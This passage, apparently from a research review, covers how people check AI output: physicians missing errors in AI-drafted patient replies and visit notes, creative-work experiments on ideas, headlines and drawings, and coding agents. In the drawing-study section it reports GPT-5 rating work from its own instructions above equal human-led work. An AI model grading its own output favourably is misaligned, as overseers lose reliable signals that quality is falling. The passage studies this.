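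- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The average physician missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis. One physician corrected all four faulty drafts.

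If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. Physicians may therefore edit a reply without checking it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The study tested 20 physicians on four errors, so the exact miss rate is uncertain, and people may be less careful when no real patient is waiting. But errors in everyday use are probably rarer than four in 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, rarer errors would be even easier to miss.

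The simulation also had no group that answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have overlooked the signs of a blood clot anyway, so the number of errors that got past review doesn't show how many of those misses the drafts caused.

Better evidence of automation bias itself comes from medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review describes a stronger effect from fluent text as plausible, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

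Reviewers may do better when they already know the case, though the evidence here is a single error. In the emergency department in Seoul, Song and colleagues found one fabrication in 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. All six physicians except the least experienced deleted it. The physicians had already written up the same patients that day, so the record was fresh in their memory.

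### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

An *AI scribe* records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a visit note. The doctor who reviews the note was at the consultation, so checking it should be easier than checking a drafted reply to a patient they may hardly remember.

Clinicians mostly edit AI-drafted visit notes to correct clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues, who also wrote the review of patient messages, classified 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, and some edits fell into several categories. Only 7% concerned tone or degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. The sample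 included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they approve a draft unchanged or what errors they miss.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 drafts for errors after their own consultations (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5% and misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 5.3%, at least one error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. These are only the errors the physicians noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

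In a separate set of 960 notes, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unchanged. How much they changed had little to do with how many errors they reported. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, although they had found nothing wrong with any of the 26 drafts they rated. Family doctors changed a median of 8% and gave some of their drafts much lower scores. A high edit rate here may mostly reflect how particular doctors in a specialty are about their notes, though the two sets didn't necessarily contain the same notes and only 21 of the edited ones came from ear, nose and throat doctors.

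### Why omissions are harder to spot

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the doctor has to remember the missing fact without a prompt, and a fluent note gives no sign that anything is missing. A false statement, by contrast, is on the page, where the doctor can compare it with what happened.

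*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences. The error rates were 1.47% of note sentences for inventions and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions. Of the inventions, 44% were serious, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Together, these rates imply a serious invention in about 0.65% of note sentences and a serious omission in about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Because a transcript normally has many more sentences than the note, a typical consultation probably produces more serious omissions than serious inventions.

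Some omissions are reasonable, however. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts and checked the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those notes, the physician had left out the same item.

### Time saved by AI scribes

The time savings in stronger studies are modest. O'Kane and colleagues describe a trial in which only one of two commercial scribes did better than usual care. Studies that compare a clinic before and after it introduces a scribe generally report shorter writing times, but most have no control group, and several also found longer notes. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

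The largest estimate comes from *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), which covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centers. Those who adopted a scribe saved 13 minutes of computer work per eight scheduled hours, or about 3% of the day. Trainee doctors saved 94 minutes. Raka and colleagues attribute the difference to trainees' heavier paperwork, but trainees are also still learning what belongs in a note. According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether the notes that trainees approve are accurate. The published studies of scribes measure time and burden, and don't establish whether clinicians of any rank catch the errors.

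### The origin of the 63.6% figure

O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of dictated notes in a passage about reviewing AI-drafted notes, writing that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that American doctors had dictated in 2016, before LLMs could draft a note. The software only converted speech to text. A professional transcriptionist then corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

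| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. This isn't a fair comparison of the two professions, because the remaining errors may have been the hardest to find, and half the notes waited nearly a day or longer for a signature. An AI scribe usually sends its draft straight to the doctor, so the drop from 14.7% to 7.8% is more relevant there, though the comparison is still loose.

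The software's errors also differed from those of an LLM. In one example, it turned Rapamune, a drug that prevents organ rejection, into verapamil, a heart drug. It also produced nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for an instruction to follow up in three to five days. Nonsense is easy to notice, but an LLM's mistakes tend to fit smoothly into the surrounding text, so we can't assume that either 63.6% or 7.8% holds for today's scribes.

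### Aids to checking

A second model could check each draft before the doctor sees it, but such checkers also seem to be worse at detecting omissions than wrong values. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight kinds of fault in records of clinical tasks and measured how well LLM judges told faulty records from sound ones. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart, the judges scored 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes, but 0.45 to 0.74 on missing steps and misused evidence.

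*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on correct and faulty versions of the same clinical text. It counted a success only when a model judged both versions correctly, because a model that flagged every text would catch every error but be useless. Models often found the relevant passage but gave both versions the same verdict.

False alarms also add to reading time. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), about half or more of the problems flagged by an automatic checker were not real hallucinations. The system corrected its own answers, and only 1.7% of the final ones contained a genuine error, so the false alarms mostly wasted computing time. If a doctor had reviewed every flag, about half of those reviews would have been unnecessary.

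LLMs can find errors that human reviewers have missed. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models found impossible scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumor stages in recently published cancer guidelines that experts had already reviewed. They found these errors only when explicitly asked for an audit. When asked to update a guideline, they tended to copy existing errors.

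Linking each sentence in a note to the matching moment in the recording would make false statements quicker to check. It wouldn't help anyone notice a missing symptom, because the note has no sentence to link. A tool for catching omissions would have to start from the recording and list what the note leaves out, and someone would still have to decide which items matter.

Reviewers can also practice finding errors. Raka and colleagues propose giving trainees simulated consultations and draft notes with planted errors, then comparing how many errors the trainees found with how many they thought they had found. The researchers haven't tested whether this improves detection, but it would show trainees how much they miss.

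### Approval and detection

Hospitals that rely on a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve the output, assume that this person will find the errors, but the approval rate can't confirm this. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians accepted 93.3% of an AI system's messages to simulated patients, with or without edits. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message in only 55% of cases. Many of the accepted messages therefore needed correction first, and neither percentage shows how many errors the physicians overlooked.

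If a clinic's model writes 1,000 drafts and 50 contain a serious error, close to the rate in the Davis notes, a reviewer who catches all 50 approves the other 950 (95%) unchanged. A reviewer who catches only a third of the errors, like the physicians in the simulation, approves 983 (98%). The approval rates differ by three percentage points, but the second reviewer sends 33 patients a reply with a serious error.

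Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of notes that doctors leave unedited, which could reveal a sudden drop in vigilance but not cases where doctors reword a draft and leave its error in place. Hospitals already have plenty of data for a better check. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) collected 146,681 sets of patient message, draft and final reply from about three months at Stanford. Comparing the drafts with the replies shows what clinicians changed. Finding the errors they left in requires checking a random sample of the sent replies against the patients' messages and records.

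## Who gives the direction: experiments with ideas, headlines and repeated redesign

Researchers who study creative work rely mostly on people's ratings, because they can't check an idea for a new product the way a doctor checks a draft against the patient's record. They also measure how much the results vary from person to person and whether people feel that the work is their own, which hardly matter in a discharge summary. Their experiments differ in who leads. In some, the model writes and a person approves, and in others the model only asks questions and the person writes.

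### Rewriting an idea or asking about it

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested both arrangements with 486 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone had to think of a new use for features of a car, such as its cameras, sensors or lights. One group worked alone, and the other four had help from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025:

- In the ordinary chatbot group, people could use the model however they liked.
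- In the model-led group, people typed an idea of at most ten words. The model rewrote it as a fuller and more original idea of up to 40 words, which they could then change.
- In the suggestion group, the model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the idea, but people wrote the final version themselves.
- In the question group, the model mentioned a fact or an analogy and asked how it might change the idea. People came up with alternatives, chose one and answered more questions, for instance about who would use it.

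The model-led arrangement is a form of guided generation. In its question mode, the model gives the prompts and the person responds. One participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls. After reading in the model's output that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a personal security system.

Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness on a seven-point scale. The table gives the effect on quality as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Software measured diversity by converting each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating the idea's distance from the average of the group's other ideas.

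| Arrangement | Quality (1–7) | Effect on quality (*d*) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2.68 | – | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.02 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.55 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.13 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.36 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Only the model-led and question groups produced significantly better ideas than people working alone. Access to a chatbot by itself made no significant difference. None of the groups did very well, since a 3 on the raters' scale means "low".

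Maier and colleagues compared the quality of each mode only with the control group, not with the other mode. The average for rewriting is 0.15 points above the average for questions. Based on the published averages and spreads, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the modes were equally good, so the difference isn't significant. But the true gap could be anywhere from 0.07 points in favor of questions to 0.37 in favor of rewriting, and 0.37 is nearly as large as the gain from rewriting over the control group (0.43). The experiment was too small to show that the two modes are equally good.

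A second experiment gives better evidence that they are. 640 people invented products costing less than £40 for university students, and 320 students rated them. The effect on quality, compared with working alone, was 0.50 for a single rewrite and 0.49 for questions. Suggestions again had almost no effect (0.04). In a new model-led version, people twice picked from several ideas the model had written, and the effect was 0.39.

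The students also said how likely they would be to buy each product. Their answers averaged 2.51 for products from the question group, 2.34 for those from people working alone and 2.24 for those from the single rewrite. The rewritten ideas therefore scored below the unaided ones, although Maier and colleagues write that the higher quality of the rewritten ideas carried over into purchase intent. A rewrite may make an idea sound better without making the product more attractive.

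In both experiments, every idea in the model-led groups began with a few words from a person. Neither experiment included ideas that the model produced entirely by itself, so it's impossible to tell whether those words helped.

### How much the range of ideas narrowed

In the first experiment, ideas from the question group were considerably more diverse than ideas the model had rewritten (*d* = 0.76). The difference was about half as large in the second experiment (*d* = 0.39).

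The advantage of questions over the other modes was less consistent across the two experiments. In the second, people with the ordinary chatbot had more diverse ideas than the question group. The suggestion group's ideas had been less diverse than the question group's in the first experiment, but in the second their diversity was 1.04 higher than with a single rewrite. When people picked from the model's ideas over two rounds, diversity was about the same as with questions. A single rewrite narrowed the range of ideas in both experiments, but which alternative best avoids this seems to depend on the task.

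Some of the narrowing in the first experiment may come from how the ideas were written. Maier and colleagues compared people's first ideas with their final ones and found that diversity fell by 0.09 in the model-led group and rose by 0.07 in the question group. But the model-led group's first ideas were 0.13 more diverse than the question group's before the model had done anything. Random assignment should have made the groups about equal at the start. The most likely explanation is that only the model-led group had to limit each first idea to ten words, and the software may give very short texts higher diversity scores.

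The final texts also differed in form. The model condensed each idea into one polished proposal, while people working alone sometimes listed several loosely connected uses. The raters were told to judge only the first use on such a list, but the software measured the whole text. In the second experiment, everyone had the same 15-word limit for the first idea, which may partly explain why the gap between rewriting and questions was smaller.

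In a sample of 20 model-led conversations, 90% of participants accepted the model's rewrite of their idea without developing it further. In the question group, all 20 contributed something of substance. Participants who developed their ideas more had more diverse ideas, but not better ones.

### Whose idea it is

People in the question group felt more ownership of their ideas than people in the model-led group (*d* = 0.57), though less than people who had worked alone. The question group found the task about as demanding as people who worked alone did, while the model-led group found it much easier. Questions and rewriting both improved the ideas, but only rewriting reduced mental effort, and it also reduced ownership more.

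Involving people more often doesn't necessarily increase their sense of ownership. In the second experiment, people who twice picked from the model's ideas made more decisions than people who received a single rewrite, but scored lower on ownership. The question group scored 1.33 higher than those who picked ideas and 0.49 higher than those who received a rewrite. A rewrite at least starts from the person's own idea, whereas picking one of the model's alternatives can mean giving that idea up.

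*CoWriter*, a writing system that leads its user through brainstorming, outlining, drafting and review, also seems to increase ownership. In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) asked 14 graduate students to write one blog post with it and another with an ordinary chat window and shared document. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven students were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one preferred the other post. CoWriter sessions had more messages from the system (25, compared with 16) but were slightly shorter (62 minutes, compared with 68).

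The study doesn't isolate the effect of involvement, because CoWriter also had a separate reviewing agent, a progress log and more precise citations. It also didn't include posts written by people alone or by the model without help. People liked a system that required more of them, but the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their own contributions.

### Guiding, selecting and editing headlines

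*Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023), an older study, tested three things a person can do with a model's text: choose it, guide it and edit it. The study recruited 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing, and each produced headlines for 20 news articles. Ten people wrote by hand, and the other 30 used a version of GPT-3.5 that was state of the art in July 2022. Of those 30, ten chose from three headlines by the model, and ten first picked keywords for the model to emphasize and then chose. The last ten picked keywords, chose a headline and could then edit it.

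Twenty evaluators then ranked six headlines for each article, including the published one and one that the model had written alone. A lower rank is better:

| How the headline was written | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Published original | 3.2 |
| Model only | 3.2 |
| Keywords and selection | 3.4 |
| Keywords, selection and editing | 3.4 |
| Selection only | 3.7 |
| By hand | 3.8 |

Picking keywords improved the headlines, but editing them afterwards made no difference to the ranking and took longer. Ding and colleagues conclude that guiding and selecting bring the most benefit for the least effort. This holds for the arrangements that involved a person, but the model's own headlines ranked at least as high and took no human effort.

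Most of the edits were small. One participant replaced "ruining the environment" with "contributing to climate change" in a question headline about your lawn. The evaluators gave each headline one overall rank for taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth, so an edit that made a headline more accurate but less exciting could leave its rank unchanged, even if a newspaper might want that edit.

Headlines that people had chosen from three options ranked significantly lower than headlines the model had written alone. This is odd, because choosing should lower the ranking only if the choosers' taste differs from the evaluators'. A more likely explanation is the small sample in the model-only arm, which had just 20 headlines, one per article, and all 20 evaluators ranked each of them. The other arms had 200 headlines each, with about two rankings per headline. A few headlines that happened to be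 good could have raised the model-only average considerably, and the significance test didn't allow for this.

Participants didn't feel more in control when they could edit the headline. Ding and colleagues suspect their survey question was too vague to detect a difference, because it asked only whether people could influence the headline.

### Fifteen rounds of drawing an animal

Guiding and selecting are also very different jobs when the work goes through many rounds. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, using 18 experiments and two more for rating the results, with 737 participants altogether. *Vibe coding* means programming by telling a model in ordinary language what to change, without writing the code oneself.

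The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a tiger or a penguin, in SVG, code that describes an image as shapes and colors. An *instructor* compared the reference picture with the latest drawing and said what to change. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, then rewrote the code. In the next round, a *selector* decided whether to keep the new drawing or go back to the previous one, and the instructor continued from there. Each chain had 15 rounds. People who took no part in the drawing rated how closely the results resembled the reference.

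In the main comparison, either people or GPT-5 filled both roles in 30 chains. Their drawings differed in quality by only 0.06 points at the start. By the end, the human-led drawings were 1.01 points ahead (*d* = 1.49), because they had improved by 23% while the AI-led ones had become worse. Ten people who each worked through whole chains alone did about as well as groups who took turns, so the human advantage didn't come from combining several people's ideas.

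The average human instruction was 18 words long and named something to change, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in detail, down to the texture of its fur. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't stop the decline. Even its short instructions contained more description and less about what was wrong with the current drawing.

### Who instructs and who selects

Hu and colleagues changed the two roles separately, so they could see which one needed a person. The table shows average similarity in the last three rounds. The scores for the all-human and all-AI chains are calculated from the reported differences.

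| Instructor | Selector | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
| Human | Human | 2.70 |
| Human | None | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | Human | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | None | 1.68 |

When a person gave the instructions, scores were slightly higher with GPT-5 selecting the drawings than with a person selecting them, but the difference wasn't significant. When GPT-5 gave the instructions and a person selected, scores were much lower, though still 0.59 points above the all-AI chains. Those human selectors kept only 34% of the new drawings, so about two rounds in three produced nothing they wanted.

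GPT-5's selections seem to have helped, because human-instructed chains scored 0.62 points higher with them than with no selection. This is surprising, since GPT-5 was a poor judge of individual drawings. Its scores were about two points higher than people's, and over all rounds they showed no difference between human-led and AI-led work. Choosing the better of two drawings may be easier than scoring one, as it was for LLM judges of documents. GPT-5 also accepted only 38% of the new drawings in human-instructed chains, while human selectors accepted 66%, so it may have helped mainly by rejecting risky changes.

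In the early rounds, GPT-5 also rated AI-led drawings 0.34 points higher than human-led ones, while human raters saw almost no difference. GPT-5 had written the code for both kinds of drawing, so it was favoring the results of its own instructions. A team that used the same model to direct and grade the work could easily miss that the work was getting worse.

### Replacing some of the people

Hu and colleagues also tried chains in which people handled 75%, 50% or 25% of the rounds and GPT-5 handled the rest. The final scores were 2.23, 2.02 and 1.85. Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds lowered the score by 0.47 points from that of the all-human chains, nearly half the difference between all-human and all-AI chains. None of the mixed chains improved over time, which suggests people spent some of their rounds repairing damage from GPT-5's rounds.

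Having people in a quarter of the rounds raised the score by only 0.17 points over all-AI chains, a difference that was not quite significant. Results were much better when people gave every instruction and GPT-5 made every selection than when people and GPT-5 alternated, and each person still did only half the job in each round.

Hu and colleagues didn't report how long the instructions took to write. The instructions were short, but someone had to look at the drawing in each of the 15 rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether five human instructions would have produced most of the gain.

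### Does AI direction always fail?

GPT-5 was at a disadvantage in the main experiment because it saw the reference picture but read the current drawing only as code, while people saw the finished image. In a smaller test where GPT-5 saw the image instead of the code, its drawings no longer became worse, and the human lead was 0.59 points. When it received both, its results were worse again, and the human lead was 1.25 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that missing information didn't cause GPT-5's weaker results. The image-only result suggests that it may have been part of the cause, though each of these tests had only ten chains.

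Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each tested in place of GPT-5 as instructor and selector. Claude reached 2.25 and Gemini 1.81, and neither showed a clear upward or downward trend. AI-led chains therefore failed to improve across all the models and versions, but the outright collapse occurred mainly with GPT-5.

All three models are about a year old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones. A newer model would probably start from a much better drawing. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reproduces images in SVG almost faithfully at the first attempt, which would leave a human instructor little to correct. But that benchmark didn't test repeated rounds, and even a strong model's output can get worse as it keeps working. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that code by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mostly deteriorated as the models kept extending it.

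Other tasks show no collapse. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) used a model that can interpret images to criticize web pages. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its own pages using this criticism, the best version scored 10.8% higher than the first. The best of several versions can't score lower than the first, and the judge was also a model, but average scores also rose from round to round. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), coding agents that went over their own output again usually changed nothing, and at most 2.9% of the extra rounds lowered its quality. Extra rounds without a person may therefore be useful, useless or harmful, depending on whether the model can tell what is still wrong.

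### One person in a chain of story writers

Some of the same researchers later tested where a single person is most useful. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), short stories went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, and in others separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, did the work. Independent readers rated the AI stories more creative, at 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories. But the human stories were far more diverse, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.19 on a measure similar to the one in the car experiment.

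Two AI chains with the same prompt produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as a substitute for his lost daughter. The model mostly paraphrased or elaborated on the existing text, while people more often cut or transformed it. In one human draft, the writer ignored the plan and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person turned him into an AI waking up for the first time, and the story's creativity score rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

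Li and colleagues then had people do one of the jobs in an otherwise AI-run chain. Human planning made the stories more diverse and kept them as creative as the all-AI ones. Human revision also made them more diverse, but less creative. Human drafting and reviewing had much less effect on diversity. Planning also required less human involvement than revision, because planners stepped in once per story and revisers twice.

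This resembles the benefit of the course catalogue, where people also contributed at the start. In AutoResearchClaw, by contrast, early input alone barely helped. A human story plan adds something GPT-4 Turbo wouldn't have thought of, and the later steps involve no experimental results to misreport. The human writers were also paid volunteers with about 15 minutes per task, and professional editors might have revised the stories without making them less creative.

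### Why a model's rewrite can help and its direction can fail

When the model took over, people got better ideas in the car experiment but worse results in the drawing experiment. The number of rounds may be one reason for the difference. The drawings were equally good at first whether GPT-5 or a person gave the instructions, and a gap then grew by less than 0.1 points per round. The drawing experiment would have found no difference if it had stopped after one refinement, as the single rewrite did.

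The number of rounds can't be the whole explanation, because the AI-run story chains didn't become less creative with revision. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of AI agents that repeatedly rewrote stories became more creative, though less diverse. But those stories had no target to match, so readers may like an unexpected detail, whereas an extra stripe on the tiger makes the drawing less accurate. Many rounds are therefore riskier when the result has to match something specific.

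The experiments also measured different things. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) notes that novelty belongs to a single work and diversity to a set of works, so a tool can raise one and lower the other. When many people use the same model, each gets something close to the model's most probable output. That may be better than what they would have written, but it's also similar to what everyone else gets. In one study the paper describes, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas people developed with ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with others, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

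How much this matters depends on whether someone needs one good idea or the best of many. Suppose a carmaker collects 100 ideas and develops only the best. If the scores in the first car experiment follow a bell curve, the best of 100 unaided ideas would score about 4.81 and the best of 100 rewritten ones about 4.97. This gap of 0.16 points is smaller than the average advantage of 0.43 because the rewritten ideas also varied less in quality. If half of the rewritten ideas were near-copies of the others, the carmaker would effectively have only 50 to choose from, and the best would score about 4.77, slightly below the best unaided idea. These figures are rough because some of the spread in scores is disagreement among raters. Someone who needs a single idea would still do better on average with the rewrite.

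## Software: assistants, agents and the people who review their code

Programmers can use a language model as an *assistant*, which suggests code and answers questions while they work, or as a *coding agent*, which takes a request, edits the files, runs the program and hands over a finished change. GitHub Copilot is a widely used assistant, but it is not an example of co-pilot mode, despite its name. Working with an agent is usually guided generation followed by draft-and-edit. A computer can do part of the checking by running the finished program, which isn't possible with a discharge summary or a headline.

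### The same kind of task with an assistant and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The 20 participants were students who regularly used Copilot or a similar assistant but had never used a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on one type of task: analyzing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program or fixing a bug.

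The students solved more tasks with the agent. Chen and colleagues report an increase of 35% (±15%) but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. No student solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot alone.

Students spent 25.1 minutes on each correct solution with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. But the agent worked by itself for about another 15 minutes, so the whole task took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. The time saved is only useful to people who have something else to do while the agent works, and one student complained of "just kind of sitting there".

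The 12.5 minutes probably leave out some reviewing. With the agent, Chen and colleagues counted the time from its last action until it started on the student's next message. A student who read the finished code and was satisfied had no reason to send another message, so that reading didn't count. With Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish.

Students also had more trouble understanding what the agent had done, with 55% saying they understood Copilot's output better and 25% the agent's. The paper calls this difference significant, but at *p* = 0.07 it narrowly misses the paper's own threshold. One student asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another hadn't expected ten new files with over 1,000 lines each. Three-quarters found the agent less mentally demanding, and one wrote that it was "easy for me not to think", which is worrying when the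 user has to review the code. Only 20% wanted to go on using the agent instead of Copilot.

The experiment did not test students working without AI or the agent working alone. However, Chen and colleagues chose benchmark questions that existing agents had failed to solve, so the students probably contributed something to the correct solutions. Three of the four authors work for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

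### Guiding a system before letting it run

*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that did include an automatic arm. Its system writes small Python programs, or tools, that turn a title and abstract into a full scientific document. A Coach agent decides which tool to build next, a Coder writes it, a Critic judges it and a Capitalizer stores it for reuse. Ten young data scientists took part in 60-minute sessions and could correct any agent before or after its turn. The experiment's score measures how closely the generated document resembles an existing one on the same subject.

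| How the 60 minutes were used | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All automatic | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| All human-guided | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 30 guided, then 30 automatic | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| 50 guided, then 10 automatic | 46.9 | 59.2 |

Human guidance throughout produced slightly worse results than no guidance, but guidance followed by an automatic run produced better results than either. This is probably because people are good at explaining what the tool should do and where it will run, while the system can try many versions quickly. The system generated 60 candidate programs in the last ten minutes of the 50-minute schedule.

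Each row covers only three runs, though. If the top score is the best of those three, the advantage of the half-and-half schedule would come from a single good run, because its other two runs averaged 36.0, compared with 35.8 for the other two automatic runs and 40.8 for the other two on the 50-minute schedule.

People spent 80% of their time on the Coder, 15% on the Coach, 5% on the Critic and almost none on the Capitalizer. Much of what they told the Coder was information it couldn't have guessed, such as which databases it could reach and where to find the access keys. After one participant supplied the missing details, the Coder produced valid requests on its next attempt. Such facts, like a department's grading policy in the course-materials experiment, could go into a form at the start, which might save some of that time. Daull and colleagues also found that the effects of a mistaken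 early correction could compound, because the system kept feeding it back to the agents.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known study of AI assistance in programming is METR's trial from early 2025, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

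The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, or a little over half of the 19-minute slowdown.

That result is now mostly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR (2026) began repeating the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the original trial. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the true effect could be from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, and the true effect for them could be from 15% less to 9% more.

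METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

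A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that developers can tell, to some extent, which tasks AI will speed up. TFD estimates a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% over those that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. If the tasks developers kept out of the experiment were like this second group, or more extreme, the true average speedup would be higher.

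Other methods have different biases. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions, but notes that these estimates probably overstate the benefit because there are no transcripts of work done without AI. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two measures can differ because people use AI to build things they wouldn't otherwise have had time for, such as an interactive dashboard.

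METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone used one of the two models, so the experiment measures the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of AI over unaided work. It also counted only human time, as the OpenHands study did for its agent.

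### Code that reviewers didn't ask for

All these participants chose their tools or agreed to test them, but the people who review AI-written code in open-source projects often did neither. A contributor submits a *pull request* (a proposed set of changes), which a maintainer discusses, rejects or *merges* into the project.

Maintainers merge agents' pull requests somewhat less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found merge rates of 76.8% for 31,268 pull requests by agents and 82.8% for 6,135 by people. The gap was much larger in five projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, where the same maintainers handled both kinds. They merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, nearly all of them by the agent Devin, and 80% of people's.

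Stricter reviewing explains only part of that difference. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and nearly all of those were then merged. That gap in approvals accounts for about 18 of the 39 percentage points. The other 21 come from people who merged their own work without approval. An agent usually can't do that, so merge rates alone exaggerate how much stricter reviewers are with agents.

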